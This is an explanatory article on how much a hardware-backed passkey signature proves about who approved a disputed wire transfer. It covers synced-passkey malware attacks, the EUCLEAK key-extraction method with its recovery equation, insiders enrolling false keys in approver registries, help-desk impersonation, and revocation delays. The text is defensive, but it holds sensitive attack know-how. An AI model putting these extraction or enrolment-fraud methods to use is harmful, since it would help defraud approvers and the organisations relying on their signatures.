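Some authenticators offer only self-attestation, in which the new key signs a statement about itself, and others offer no attestation at all. In both cases, according to W3C, the company has no evidence of where the key came from. Years later, it could not tell whether the key came from Chen's phone or from a program on Chen's laptop. An approver who wanted to be able to deny approvals could enrol such a program.

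Attestation happens only at enrolment, not with each approval. If researchers later find a flaw in a device model, the old attestations still verify, but the company may want to withdraw every key held in that model. It can identify those keys if it kept the attestations. Anyone who steals the attestation key itself can make false attestations about any key.

### Why a synced passkey depends on the cloud account

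According to Google's *Sign-in to your applications & websites with passkeys*, a user's password manager saves passkeys and syncs them to other devices. An approver who accepts the phone's suggestions may therefore create a synced passkey when the company's policy requires a device-bound one.

A thief may be able to get a synced passkey without the approver's phone. A tablet at home may hold the same key behind a weaker passcode, and anyone who can add a device to the cloud account or get through its recovery process may obtain a copy. The key's protection therefore depends partly on the strength of the account's password and recovery process.

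In August 2026 Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published attacks on passkeys synced through Google Password Manager. The attacks apply to Chrome on Windows PCs with a TPM and require malware already on the PC. The most serious one, Golden Pass-ta-key, gives the attacker all the account's synced passkeys in a form that can be shared or sold.

The TPM didn't prevent this because the 32-byte master secret that unlocks the passkeys does not always stay in protected hardware. HotHardware's *Google Synced Passkeys Can Be Hijacked By Malware In New Attack* explains that Chrome receives it temporarily when a user adds a device or recovers the account. Google had no way to replace or revoke a stolen master secret, so any passkey added to the account later was exposed too, including any new approval key Chen might have created there.

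If Chen's approval key was synced this way, malware on a home computer could have led to the disputed signature while the missing phone stayed locked, and the loss of the phone would be a coincidence.

### A stolen phone that stays locked

Schrock deals with stolen devices in one sentence: "A stolen authenticator with user verification still requires the biometric/PIN." How far that is true depends on what the attacker has.

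| What happened | Can the attacker sign? | Would the approver notice? | Does the signature look different? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief takes a locked device | Only by guessing the PIN or fooling the sensor | Yes, once they miss the device | No |
| The thief also knows the passcode | Yes, unless theft protection insists on a fingerprint or face | Yes, unless the thief returns the device first | No |
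| Malware uses the key on the approver's device | Yes, if it can obtain or get around user verification | Perhaps only an unexpected prompt | No |
| Someone extracts or clones the key | Yes, without the device | Probably not | Usually not, though the counter or backup flags may give it away |

Schrock is right that a thief can't approve payments with a locked device. A thief who snatches the device while it is unlocked should also fail, because each approval needs a new verification check. But this depends on the company requiring verification. If a company accepts only a tap on a security key, anyone who has the key can approve payments.

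A thief also needs a pending request to approve, and in the example each request expires after fifteen minutes. An ordinary phone thief would be unlikely to know that a request for $2,400,000 was coming. A colleague might know, or someone who had taken control of the agent and could trigger the request. If a thief did sign for Chen, they probably had inside knowledge or were very lucky.

Chen would eventually notice that the phone was gone, but in the example this happens only after the money has left.

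### When the thief knows the passcode

AppleInsider explains that an iPhone with standard settings asks for the passcode after a failed face or fingerprint check. Google likewise accepts a PIN or swipe pattern for passkeys. Although the device still requires the PIN, as Schrock promises, a thief who learned it by watching Chen unlock the phone can approve a payment, and the verification flag will be on.

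Apple (2025) calls a thief who also learns the passcode a "much more rare threat" than an ordinary thief. That is plausible for phone theft in general, but someone who approves multimillion-dollar payments is a more attractive target. Colleagues also have many opportunities to see the approver's passcode, and one of them could borrow the phone and return it before the owner noticed.

Phone makers now have protections against a thief who knows the passcode, and as of 2026 these cover passkeys. Apple's *About Stolen Device Protection for iPhone* lists using passkeys saved in Keychain, Apple's password store, among the actions that require Face ID or Touch ID with no passcode alternative. To register a new face or fingerprint, the user must pass a biometric check, wait an hour and pass a second one. Without that rule, a thief with the passcode could add their own face and then use the passkey.

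By default, these rules apply only when the phone is away from familiar locations such as home and work. The passcode still works in those places, so a colleague who knows it could use it at the office. Users can apply the rules everywhere by choosing "Always" in the settings. The feature may be on by default, but if it isn't, the owner has to turn it on before the phone is stolen.

Android's equivalent is Identity Check. According to Google's *Android enhances theft protection with Identity Check and expanded features*, it requires a biometric check to access passkeys outside trusted places, even if the thief knows the PIN. 9to5Google also lists changes to fingerprints and faces among the protected actions. Stanetsky and colleagues write that Google extended Identity Check during 2025 to every app that uses Android's standard biometric prompt, including Google Password Manager and banking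 apps. It therefore also covers any approval app that uses the prompt. The feature is optional, as Android Authority notes, and does not apply in trusted places.

If Chen's passkey was in Keychain, Stolen Device Protection was on and the phone was across town at 17:24:40, a thief with the passcode could not have used the passkey to approve the payment. If the phone was still at Chen's workplace and the default setting applied, the passcode would have been enough. The receipt is identical in both cases, so Chen's company would need evidence of the phone's settings and location to tell which one applied. Neither phone maker's protection covers a separate security key, which has its own PIN or fingerprint check.

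Owners can also lock or erase a missing phone remotely. Google's Remote Lock works from any web browser, with an optional security question to stop strangers from locking someone else's phone. An iPhone owner can mark the phone as lost on Apple's website. If Stolen Device Protection is on, a thief away from familiar locations must pass a biometric check to turn Lost Mode off.

These measures start only when the owner notices the loss, and Chen noticed too late. The phone also has to be online to receive the command. Erasing the phone removes its copy of the key, but not copies on other devices, and may destroy evidence of who used the phone. The public key stays in the approver registry until the company withdraws it.

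### Malicious software on the approver's device

Malware often doesn't need to steal the key. Ganesan notes that malicious code running with the user's ordinary rights can't extract a key from secure hardware but can try to get the hardware to sign. He argues that such code can't forge a human approval, because the approver's passkey requires a human gesture. However, he excludes attackers with administrator rights on the machine, and malware on the approver's own device could attack in ways other than forgery.

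Such malware could wait until Chen expects an approval request and then use the fingerprint prompt to get a different payment approved. Chen's finger, key and phone would all be genuine, but the display would misrepresent the payment, as happened at Bybit. Malware could also attack the software that manages the passkeys. Android Authority's *Think passkeys protect you from hacking and malware?* (2026) reports three attack paths in Unit 42's work, which exploit device trust, onboarding and recovery without breaking the passkeys' cryptography.

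Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, similarly argues that researchers who report "broken" passkeys have usually compromised the browser, device or application, and that any login method carries those risks. This is a good argument for preferring passkeys to passwords, but the bank wants to know whether Chen approved the wire. Malware on Chen's phone would undermine the signature as evidence just as much as a flaw in the key would.

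The device never goes missing in these attacks, so Chen might notice nothing more than an extra prompt. The signature also looks normal, because the real key produced it inside the real device, the verification flag is on, the counter has risen by the usual amount, and the attestation from enrolment is still accurate.

A 2026 flaw in Windows 11 showed that an attacker may be able to reuse an old signature instead of obtaining a new one. Windows recorded login signatures in its event log, where accounts without special rights could read them, sometimes from another computer. Microsoft's Entra ID login service did not properly stop people from reusing them. Notebookcheck reports that the private key stayed protected, but an attacker could have taken over privileged cloud accounts. Microsoft closed the main flaw on 14 July. A copied approval signature would be less useful to an attacker than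 a copied login signature because it covers one payment, and the payment system should accept it only once.

### Extracted and cloned keys

Schrock's assurance fails completely once someone has extracted the key. The device checks the fingerprint or PIN before signing, but a thief who has the key can sign without the device. The thief's software can set the flags byte to 5 and choose a suitable count. A verifier then receives a signed report that the check succeeded, even though no check took place.

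The thief can still make mistakes. Chen's next real approval may trigger a signature counter warning. If the stolen key was a synced passkey, a flags byte of 5 would also be wrong, because that value marks the key as device-bound. A company that recorded the backup flags at enrolment could notice the apparent change from synced to device-bound, which the standard does not allow.

Two flaws in chips from the German manufacturer Infineon show that attackers can extract keys from certified hardware. The first, ROCA, became public in 2017. Infineon's software generated weak RSA keys (an older type of key pair), and an attacker with enough computing power could work out some private keys from their public keys without touching the device. Yubico's *Infineon RSA Key Generation Issue* says the flaw affected TPMs in millions of computers, as well as some smart-card and OpenPGP uses of the YubiKey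 4. It did not affect the YubiKey 4's FIDO U2F login function, the forerunner of passkeys, or RSA keys that users had generated elsewhere. Schrock's device-bound keys use ES256 or Ed25519, so ROCA would not have exposed them.

EUCLEAK, which NinjaLab published in 2024, does concern ES256. This is a version of the ECDSA signature algorithm, in which the chip picks a new secret number *k* for every signature and computes

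$$s = k^{-1}(h + r\,d) \bmod n$$

Here *d* is the private key, *h* is the hash of the signed data, *n* is a public constant, and *r* and *s* together form the signature. The chip derives *r* from *k*. Anyone who learns *k* for a single signature can rearrange the equation and calculate the private key:

$$d = r^{-1}(s\,k - h) \bmod n$$

In Infineon's software, the time taken by a modular inversion varied with secret data. Thomas Roche of NinjaLab detected this variation in the chip's electromagnetic emissions and used it to recover the key from a YubiKey 5Ci. The flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 security evaluations at the highest level. A certificate from such an evaluation is therefore weaker evidence that a key could not have leaked than a court may assume.

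The attack requires a few minutes of physical access to the chip, expensive equipment, custom software and considerable skill. Yubico's *Security Advisory YSA-2024-03* (2024) rates the problem as moderate, with a severity score of 4.9 out of 10. It lists these affected products:

- the YubiKey 5 Series and Security Key Series with firmware before 5.7.0;
- the YubiHSM 2, which holds keys for servers, with firmware before 2.4.0.

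Swissbit's *Security Advisory SB-2024-01* lists the iShield Key 1 series with firmware before 3.35.0 as vulnerable too, and NinjaLab also considers Infineon's TPMs vulnerable. Yubico switched to its own cryptographic software with firmware 5.7 in May 2024, but owners cannot update older YubiKeys, so those remain vulnerable for as long as they are in use. *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) describes work by NCC Group, a security consultancy, to reproduce the attack.

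Sources disagree on whether the attacker also needs the PIN. *Yubikey Key Vulnerability* (2024) says the PIN is necessary because the key is recovered while the device is signing, and each signature requires the PIN. Swissbit's advisory says only that what the attacker must know depends on the type of credential. Under WebAuthn, the software that requests a signature tells the authenticator whether to verify the user. Some security keys can require the PIN every time regardless, which makes the attack harder. Others may sign after a touch and leave the verification flag off. A bank that requires the flag would reject such a signature, but the signature comes from the same private key and could still leak it. The bank therefore can't assume that a thief needed the PIN to extract the key.

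The owner may never find out. CyberInsider notes that an attacker could move the recovered keys to another device without raising suspicion. The attacker has to open the casing, so a careful owner might see damage. Otherwise, the owner could assume that a security key missing for an afternoon had just been misplaced. After recovering the keys, the attacker can make valid signatures without the token, as heise's *Yubikey cloning attack* explains.

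A later YubiKey flaw was much less serious. Under one version of the protocol, software must send the key a 32-byte authentication code with each command that needs user verification, but affected YubiKeys checked only 16 bytes. Guessing 16 bytes would still take up to 2^128 attempts. Yubico's *Security Advisory YSA-2025-02* (2025) gives the flaw a severity score of 2.2 and says firmware 5.7.4 fixes it.

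None of these advisories lists a phone among the affected products. If someone misused Chen's device-bound key within three and a half hours of the phone's disappearance, it is much more likely that they knew the passcode than that they extracted the key.

### What the three custody classes are worth as evidence

Schrock sorts approval keys into three classes by who holds them, and warns against reading the classes as general grades of security.

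| Class | Where the key is | What the receipt offers as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A, device-bound | In a platform authenticator or security key, used through WebAuthn | A signature by the approver's key, with a signed report of user verification |
| B, software | In the approver's own software or app | A signature by the approver's key, with no WebAuthn report of user verification |
| C, operator-held | With the operator, who signs for the approver | The operator's assertion that the approver agreed |

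Chen's key is in Class A, which Schrock advises organisations to require for high-value approvals. At best, a Class A key leaves the approver few believable explanations for a disputed signature, mainly that someone else knew the passcode, that the device had malware or that the display was misleading. For this, the company needs an attestation from enrolment, a backup-eligibility flag of 0 and a device model with no known extraction flaw. However, the attestation is optional, and the verification procedure does not reject synced passkeys. A receipt can therefore be labelled "A" even when copies of the key exist on a family tablet and in a cloud account.

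Class B covers both a key in a command-line program's keychain and a key that an app protects with a phone's secure enclave. Ganesan's four-level scale for the protection of agents' keys separates these cases. Software keys are at level 0, keys in an operating system's store without hardware isolation are at level 1, and keys in dedicated secure hardware are at level 2. Level 3 also isolates the agent's own code. If a Class B key is only a file on a laptop, malware with access to the file can copy it, and the owner would have no reason to notice. Schrock accepts Class B where WebAuthn is impractical, provided the receipt notes the lower assurance. A bank would still need to know how the approver's key was stored to decide how much the signature proves.

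A Class C signature proves little more than a recorded click does, and secure hardware helps less here than in the other classes. A server module such as the YubiHSM can stop an intruder from copying the keys, but an intruder who controls the operator's software can still use the module to sign. One break-in could then produce valid approvals in the name of every approver whose key the operator holds.

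## The registry that says which keys belong to which approvers

The bank checks the disputed signature with a public key that the registry lists under Chen's name. The bank has probably never met Chen and cannot examine the phone, so it relies on the registry to connect the key to the person. If the entry is wrong and the key belongs to somebody else, the signature is good evidence about that person rather than Chen.

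### Entries, tree and signed head

In Schrock's design, each organisation has its own registry. An entry has six fields: the approver's identifier, the public key, the custody class, the start and end of the entry's validity period, and the approver's roles. The roles matter because a policy can require approvals from people in particular positions.

The entries form a Merkle tree, the structure that the receipt log also uses. Suppose a registry has four entries, $E_1$ for Chen and $E_2$, $E_3$ and $E_4$ for three colleagues. Software hashes each entry, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes them again until a single hash, the root, remains:

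$$h_i = \text{SHA-256}(E_i)$$

$$h_{12} = \text{SHA-256}(h_1 \,\|\, h_2) \qquad h_{34} = \text{SHA-256}(h_3 \,\|\, h_4)$$

$$\text{root} = \text{SHA-256}(h_{12} \,\|\, h_{34})$$

The holder of the registry key signs the root, which produces a signed tree head. That one signature covers all four entries, because a change to any of them changes the root.

Chen's receipt needs to carry only $E_1$ and the hashes $h_2$ and $h_{34}$, which form an inclusion proof. An auditor hashes $E_1$ to get $h_1$, combines it with $h_2$ to get $h_{12}$, combines that with $h_{34}$, and compares the result with the root in a signed head that the auditor already trusts. If someone had put a different public key into $E_1$, the result would not match. In a registry with 500 entries, the proof would take nine hashes, and the auditor would still not need to contact the registry.

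The proof shows that $E_1$ was in the tree when the key holder signed the root. It does not show that $E_1$ is true, or that it is Chen's only entry. $E_4$ could contain another key under Chen's identifier, and nobody could tell this from $h_{34}$. The proof also does not show what happened to the tree afterwards. That requires a consistency proof, which the IETF's *COSE Receipts* (2024) describes as proof that a database is append-only, meaning that later versions add entries but never alter the earlier ones.

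### Replacing Chen's key

When an approver gets a new key, the organisation appends a new entry and ends the old one. A verifier uses the entry that was valid when the operator issued the request. In the specification's example, key 2026-01 signed the wire. Suppose Chen's company ends this key's entry at 18:00 on 9 June, after the loss, and the entry for a new key, 2026-02, begins at 10:00 the next morning. The table shows how an auditor would judge six signatures. Only the one on the wire comes from the specification.

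| Request issued | Key used | Recorded signing time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June, 17:21:05 | 2026-01 | 17:24:40 | Verifies under the old entry |
| 9 June, 17:21:05 | 2026-02 | 17:24:40 | Fails, because the new entry had not begun |
| 9 June, 17:55 | 2026-01 | 18:04 | Verifies under the old entry |
| 9 June, 18:10 | 2026-01 | 18:12 | Fails, because no entry for Chen was valid |
| 10 June, 11:00 | 2026-01 | 11:03 | Fails, because the old entry had ended |
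| 10 June, 11:00 | 2026-02 | 11:03 | Verifies under the new entry |

The signed approval for the disputed wire still verifies after the key rotation. This is deliberate, since otherwise every approval Chen gave in the spring would stop verifying once Chen changed phones.

The signature at 18:04 came four minutes after the old entry ended, but it passes because the request went out at 17:55. If requests last fifteen minutes, a key can produce acceptable signatures for up to fifteen minutes after its entry ends. The executor may be stricter than the auditor, because the checks Schrock prescribes before a payment also cover the signing time and any revocation evidence the policy requires.

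The company chooses the end time. If it entered 14:00, when Chen last saw the phone, the wire would fail a check against the new signed head but still pass against the head from the afternoon of 9 June. The bank and the company could then check the same receipt and reach opposite results. Schrock does not say whether an organisation may backdate an end time. A company that regretted a payment would have a reason to try, so the bank should keep the signed head it relied on when it paid.

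Relying on an old head is also risky. An auditor whose latest copy dates from 1 June would find no end time on Chen's old entry, and would accept a signature that a thief made with the old key on 10 June. Schrock requires a relying party that cares about this risk to fetch a current head online.

### A second key under Chen's name

Whoever controls the registry can forge Chen's approval without using Chen's phone, which Schrock describes as "relocating the forgery rather than preventing it". An insider at the operator could create a key pair on an office computer, add an entry that pairs Chen's identifier with the new public key, label it Class A, and sign a new tree head. When the agent next proposes a wire transfer, the insider signs the context with the new key and sets the user-verification flag in software. The signature is valid and the inclusion proof is correct, but Chen's phone has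 shown nothing.

Requiring a second approver does not help much, because the insider can enrol a key under that person's name too. The two approvers still have different identifiers, so they pass the payment system's check. Schrock acknowledges that the separation of duties fails if one human controls several enrolled identities, and relies on enrolment to prevent this.

Schrock distinguishes two claims a vendor might make about Class A and Class B keys. The claim that the operator cannot forge an approver's signature is accurate. The stronger claim, that the operator cannot obtain an unauthorised approval, also requires controls on the registry and a display that the operator did not write.

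In Chen's case, the key's history would help settle whether this happened. If the company enrolled the key in January, and Chen accepts having used it for dozens of approvals since, a false entry is implausible and the question is again who had the phone. If the key first appeared in June and has signed nothing except this wire, Chen's denial is much easier to believe. If the phone is found, Chen can also sign a test message with it. If the test shows that the phone uses a different key, the phone did not sign the wire, although Chen might have enrolled another device.

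### Who should hold the registry key

Schrock's main remedy is to keep the key that signs the registry's tree head away from the operator. The organisation must control that key, preferably in hardware. If the organisation has the operator run the registry, either an administrator at the organisation or a group of approvers who already have keys must also sign every new entry, and the receipt must include their signature. A verifier who finds a tree head signed only with an operator-held key must treat the approvals under it as the operator's own assertion, equivalent to Class C, even if every approver used a security key.

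These rules stop an operator from acting alone, which helps a company that buys its approval service from outside. They help Chen less, because a dispute over whether Chen approved the wire would be with the company, and the company's administrator can enrol a key under Chen's name as easily as a dishonest operator could. The bank has a similar problem if the company disowns the payment, because the company wrote the record that the bank relies on.

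The second party also has to know whose key it is signing. An administrator sees an identifier and a long string of characters, which doesn't show whether the private key is in Chen's phone. An attestation from enrolment identifies at most the device's model. Unless the administrator compared the key with the one on Chen's phone, either in person or by having Chen read it out, the administrator's signature isn't evidence that the key is Chen's. A new registry also has no enrolled approvers to vouch for its first few entries.

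A bank can avoid relying on the company's registry, because Schrock lets a verifier use approver keys that it obtained itself. The bank could, for example, enrol Chen's key at a branch. It would then have to run its own enrolment and learn of every key rotation, which is practical for a handful of people who release large wires, but hardly for every approver at every customer.

The existing software does not yet enforce all of this. Schrock lists three rules that the reference implementation and the published test cases do not cover, and two of them concern the registry:

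- the downgrade of approvals when only the operator has signed the tree head;
- the records of delegated authority that accompany the key proofs, and the check that a delegate's powers do not exceed those of the person who delegated them.

The third is a label in each receipt for how strictly the deployment enforces approvals. Schrock tells implementers to follow the text where the software does not yet match it. Until it does, a relying party that uses the software has to find out for itself who holds the registry key, which Schrock advises auditors to check anyway.

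The formal models of the receipt protocol leave out the registry as well. Schrock's separate model, written for the protocol-checking program Tamarin, includes a registry but assumes that the verifier has fixed in advance exactly which version counts. In a comparison model without that assumption, Tamarin found an attack in which the verifier accepts a registry that is outdated or differs from what other parties see. The model therefore supports the advice to fix the version, but it doesn't show that an organisation put the right keys in the registry.

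### Enrolment tokens

An attacker may not need control of the registry if enrolment is open to anyone who asks first. Kodathala and colleagues found this attack with Tamarin when they dropped their assumption of closed enrolment, and they call it enrolment squatting. Their gateway prevents it by requiring a one-time token, sent to the person through a separate channel, to enrol that person's first passkey.

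The token proves that whoever enrolled could read the channel it came through. Many agents can read their owner's email, so a token sent there could go straight to the attacker. Kodathala and colleagues also treat the gateway that issues the tokens as trusted, so their result doesn't protect against an insider at the operator who issues a token to themselves.

The *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) set detailed rules for a similar code. The guidelines were written for logins to online accounts, but the rules suit approval keys too. When a user adds an authenticator on a second device, the service generates a binding code that links the new device to the session on the old one. The code works once, for at most ten minutes. It must have at least 40 random bits if the user also enters an account name, and at least 112 otherwise.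 The user copies it by hand or scans it as a QR code, and the service must not send it by email.

An attacker can still trick a user into reading out a code or entering the attacker's code. NIST considers a QR code from a trusted session safer because it usually contains the service's address, so the user is less likely to end up on a fake site.

### Letting approvers look for keys they did not enrol

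Messaging services face the same problem as approval registries. A provider that distributes its users' encryption keys can add its own key to someone's account and read their messages. CONIKS, a research design from 2015, addressed this by having each user's software regularly check which keys the provider listed under the user's name. An IETF working group is now writing a standard for this approach, which is called key transparency.

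*Key Transparency Architecture* (McMillion, 2026) describes a system in which the operator has to put every key into an append-only log. Users can search the log for a name, add a new key under their own name, and monitor their entry in the background. The log provides proofs for a single name, so users don't have to download the whole log to find the relevant entries. If approvals used this system, Chen's phone would regularly check which keys the registry lists for ep:approver:jchen-controller and warn Chen about any that Chen had not enrolled.

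Schrock's inclusion proofs do not offer such a search, because they prove only that one entry is present and Chen needs to know that there are no others. But a company's registry is tiny compared with a messaging service's, so Chen's phone could download all of it.

A dishonest operator might show Chen a registry without the false entry and show the bank one that contains it. Each would receive a properly signed head and a correct proof. McMillion calls this a forked view. The protocol requires every later answer to be consistent with the earlier ones, so the operator would have to maintain both versions indefinitely. Chen and the bank could expose the fork by comparing roots, and the two conflicting signed heads would prove the operator's misconduct to anyone else.

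Somebody still has to make that comparison. Users can compare roots directly or query the log anonymously, so that the operator does not know which version to show them. An outside auditor can also check the log and sign its tree heads. This works only if the auditor does not collude with the operator, and the auditor's signatures may lag behind the log. The auditor confirms only that the operator built the tree correctly and cannot tell which phone belongs to Chen.

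The greater difficulty for approvals is that a warning can arrive too late. If Chen's phone checks the registry once a day, an insider can add a key at 17:10, use it at 17:24 and have the money hours before the warning arrives. An executor could refuse any key whose entry is less than, say, 48 hours old, which would give Chen's phone at least one chance to detect the new key and send a warning before it can be used. But an approver who really has lost a phone would then be unable to approve anything for two days, unless they have a spare key.

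The insider might also remove the false entry before Chen's phone checks the registry. In one of McMillion's arrangements, anyone who relied on a very recent entry must check later that it is still there. For approvals, the payment system would have to do this. Finally, Chen has to recognise the keys on the list, which takes some record-keeping after two new phones and a spare security key.

Key transparency is not yet a finished standard. In April 2026, the IETF's *Key Transparency (keytrans)* page listed the architecture and the protocol as working drafts, and McMillion's June text was still a draft.

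### What happens after an approver loses a phone

Checking identity at enrolment is manageable for a new employee who has a passport and works in the building. It becomes difficult when someone calls to say their phone is gone and they need a new key today, because the key on that phone would normally have identified them.

NIST lets a user who still has a working authenticator add another by logging in with it. The login must be as strong as the new authenticator's intended use requires or as strong as the account currently allows, whichever is weaker. So if an account already has an approval key, a password would not be enough to add another. After adding the authenticator, the service must notify the user through a channel independent of the enrolment.

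A user who has lost every suitable authenticator goes through account recovery, and here the evidence gets weaker. NIST grades logins in three levels, the highest of which requires a hardware-protected key. To recover an account at the middle level, a user needs one of the following:

- two recovery codes obtained by different methods;
- one recovery code and a remaining authenticator, such as a password;
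- a repeat of the original identity check.

The three kinds of code are one that the user saved at enrolment, one that the service sends on request, and one that it sends to a trusted contact. A saved code has at least 64 random bits. A code sent by text message can have six digits, or about 20 bits, and is valid for ten minutes.

The same options apply at the highest level, unless the service first checked the user's identity in person under the strictest of NIST's identity rules. So Chen might sign every approval with a key in a phone's secure hardware, lose the phone, and get a new key using a printed code and six digits from a text message. A thief with Chen's unlocked phone would receive the text message. They would still need the printed code, but people photograph such codes, and the photo could be on the phone. Only the strictest identity rules require the service to compare the person's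 face or fingerprint with the one it recorded at the first meeting. A company could reasonably require this check, or just a visit to the office, from the few people who can release millions.

Notifications are meant to catch a fraudulent recovery. NIST requires services to support at least two notification addresses per user and to send notice of every recovery to all of them except postal addresses. At the highest level, the service must also send a letter. If Chen's addresses were a mobile number and an email account, both on the missing phone, the thief would read the notices, and the letter would arrive after the wire had settled. At least one address should therefore reach a colleague or a device that Chen does not carry.

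The simplest protection is a second key. NIST advises services to encourage users to have at least two ways to authenticate, so that fewer of them need recovery. Sakimura (2025), in *On NIST SP800-63-4 and the Binding Level of Assurance*, quotes the same advice from the volume on identity checks. Chen could keep a security key in a locked drawer at home and sign with it to enrol a new phone, so nobody at a help desk would have to decide whether the caller was really Chen. The spare is another key that someone could steal, but a thief would also need its PIN.

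Removing a key requires much less evidence than adding one. NIST tells services to assume that a lost authenticator has been stolen or compromised and to invalidate it promptly. A user needs only one factor, such as a password, to report the loss. NIST reasons that failing to remove a compromised key usually does more harm than removing a good one by mistake. A service may also suspend the key first and reactivate it if the user finds the phone and logs in by other means. Chen's company should be willing to suspend the old key after a hurried phone call, but should require stronger evidence before enrolling a new one.

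### The calls to the Clorox help desk

A lawsuit by Clorox, the American maker of cleaning products, describes such a call to its help desk, which the services company Cognizant ran. According to The Record's *Clorox lawsuit says help-desk contractors handed over passwords in 2023 cyberattack*, Clorox alleges that on 11 August 2023 a criminal phoned the desk, posed as an employee and asked for a new password. The help-desk worker told the caller to connect to the company network first. The caller claimed not to have that password either, and the worker allegedly reset both passwords.

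The caller then said that the employee's multi-factor authentication, the extra check after the password, was not working. The worker reset it, reset it again when the caller phoned back, and eventually replaced the phone number that received the employee's security codes. Clorox says that nobody ever verified the caller's identity, and that the worker never sent the emails that should have alerted the employee and the employee's manager. The intruder used the account to find an employee in IT security and took over that person's account in the same way.

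Clorox puts its losses at $380 million. These are one side's allegations, though Clorox supports them with transcripts of the calls. Insurance Journal's *Lawsuit Says Clorox Hackers Got Passwords Simply by Asking* (2025) also reports Cognizant's reply that Clorox hired it for a narrow range of help-desk services and that it performed them reasonably.

Under Clorox's rules, help-desk workers were to send callers to an identity verification tool and, if it was unavailable, to ask for the account's username and the name of the caller's manager. An outsider can often find both online, so even a worker who followed the fallback rule might have let the intruder in.

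The criminal in the Clorox case obtained passwords and login codes by calling the help desk, and the same kind of call would work for approval keys if that desk enrolled them. The organisation's own key would sign the tree head, and the administrator who has to countersign the new entry would do so in good faith, relying on a help-desk ticket. The receipt would therefore pass every check even though the key belonged to the caller.

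Attackers still use this route. A 2026 alert from the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security reports several recent incidents in which support staff reset multi-factor authentication or enrolled a device for an attacker. Other attackers phone employees instead. Mandiant's *Guidance from the Frontlines* (2026) describes a growing extortion campaign in which callers get their own devices enrolled for victims' accounts. Help Net Security's *ShinyHunters flip the script on MFA in new data theft attacks* describes how one group posed in January as IT staff updating security settings, sent employees to fake login pages that captured their passwords and codes, and then registered its own devices. NIST's rule for adding authenticators might not block this second method, even at a company where every approver already has a passkey. A stolen password and code can count as a middle-level login, which is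 enough to add an authenticator for use at that level. The rule requires a stronger login only when both the account and the new authenticator are for the highest level. A company can close the gap by requiring a signature with an existing approval key before it enrols another.

Lax recovery also helps an approver who is lying. If Chen's company replaces keys after a phone call, Chen can claim that someone else enrolled the key that signed the wire transfer, and the company may struggle to disprove it. A good enrolment record would settle much of this dispute. NIST requires services to record when they bound each authenticator to an account, and recommends recording the source of the request, such as the device and its network address. For approval keys, the company should also record who checked the person's identity and how.

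## Revoking a key and stopping further approvals

Chen's company now has to stop the key on the missing phone from approving anything else. Revoking a key or an approval means declaring that nobody should rely on it any longer. After the key is revoked, the phone will still produce valid signatures for anyone who passes its check, so revocation works only when the executor receives notice of it and rejects those signatures.

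### From the missing phone to the first refusal

Suppose Chen notices the loss at 17:30 and reports it at 17:40, and an administrator ends the key's registry entry at 17:45. The payment system downloads the status of approvers' keys every 30 minutes. In the worst case, its last download was just before 17:45, so it keeps accepting the key until 18:15.

| Step | Time, 9 June | Length | Share of the total |
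|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody notices that the phone is gone | 14:00 to 17:30 | 3 h 30 min | 82% |
| Chen reports the loss | 17:30 to 17:40 | 10 min | 4% |
| An administrator changes the registry | 17:40 to 17:45 | 5 min | 2% |
| The payment system's copy expires | 17:45 to 18:15 | 30 min | 12% |

The compromise window runs from the moment someone else could first have used the key until the payment system stops accepting it. Here it was at most 4 hours and 15 minutes and may have been much shorter, since Chen last looked at the phone at 14:00 but could have lost it at 17:00.

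Faster distribution alone would help little. If the payment system received the registry change instantly, the window would shrink from 255 minutes to 225. Noticing the loss 45 minutes earlier would shorten the window as much as making all the later steps instantaneous. The wire left at 17:25:02, so Chen would have had to notice the loss by 16:40 to be sure of stopping it.

Distributing the revocation quickly matters more for payments that a thief tries to approve after Chen has noticed the theft. The old key keeps working for another 45 minutes, 30 of them because the payment system's copy is out of date. The company could avoid most of that delay by sending the revocation straight to the payment system instead of waiting for the next download.

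Even if the registry is updated instantly, a revoked key could still be used to approve some actions, because the registry rules accept a key for requests sent before its entry ended. The executor should reject any approval signed with a revoked key, regardless of when the request was sent.

### A key, an approval or a person's authority

If Chen loses a phone, the company revokes the key on it. Chen remains an approver and can use a spare key or a new one. If Chen resigns or changes jobs, the company has to remove Chen's authority instead, by changing the roles in the registry or the list of approvers in the policy. That change must cover every key Chen has. If an administrator ended only the entry for the phone, a former employee would still have a working security key.

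An approver whose key is sound may also want to withdraw a single approval without revoking the key, perhaps after spotting a wrong account number. In the example, the payment goes out only 22 seconds after Chen signs, which is too short for a change of mind. A withdrawal is more realistic while an approval waits for the second approver, or when the company schedules the payment for later.

Revoking a stolen key may not be enough, because the thief may already have signed approvals that the executor has not yet acted on. The company should also find and revoke every pending approval that the key has signed since 14:00.

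### How the executor learns that a key no longer counts

WebAuthn has no general revocation service. A passkey belongs to one website, so the website revokes it by removing the public key from its own records. Level 3 of the standard lets a site signal to the user's password manager that it no longer accepts a passkey. This signal only helps keep the manager's list of passkeys up to date, and a thief can ignore it.

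Removal is harder for approval keys because several organisations may check the same signature. If the bank enrolled Chen's key itself, a change to the company's registry doesn't update the bank's records, so somebody has to tell the bank separately. The company also shouldn't delete the key, because auditors need it to verify Chen's past approvals. An auditor working offline won't learn of the revocation. Schrock notes that a receipt still verifies if the organisation revoked the approver's key an hour after the payment.

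Systems that issue digital certificates have used several methods to distribute this information, and a company could use any of them for approval keys.

| Method | What the executor does | Longest delay after the registry change | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revocation list | Downloads a signed list of revoked keys at intervals | Until the next download, often a day | The list is old, incomplete or unavailable |
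| Live query | Queries a server about one key before each payment | Seconds, if the server's data are current | The server is down or gives a wrong answer |
| Status list | Downloads a compact signed list with a place for every credential | Until its copy expires, 30 minutes in Chen's case | The copy is old, or the download fails |
| Short-lived credential | Checks the expiry time | Until the credential expires | The approver cannot renew it, or the thief can |

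The IETF's Token Status List gives each credential a numbered position in a long string of bits. At one bit each, the status of a million credentials takes 125 kilobytes before compression. Ardur, a small project for authorising AI agents, requires verifiers to check such a list before they rely on an agent's authorisation. A company with a few hundred approvers could use any kind of list without worrying about its size, and would mainly have to decide how often to refresh it.

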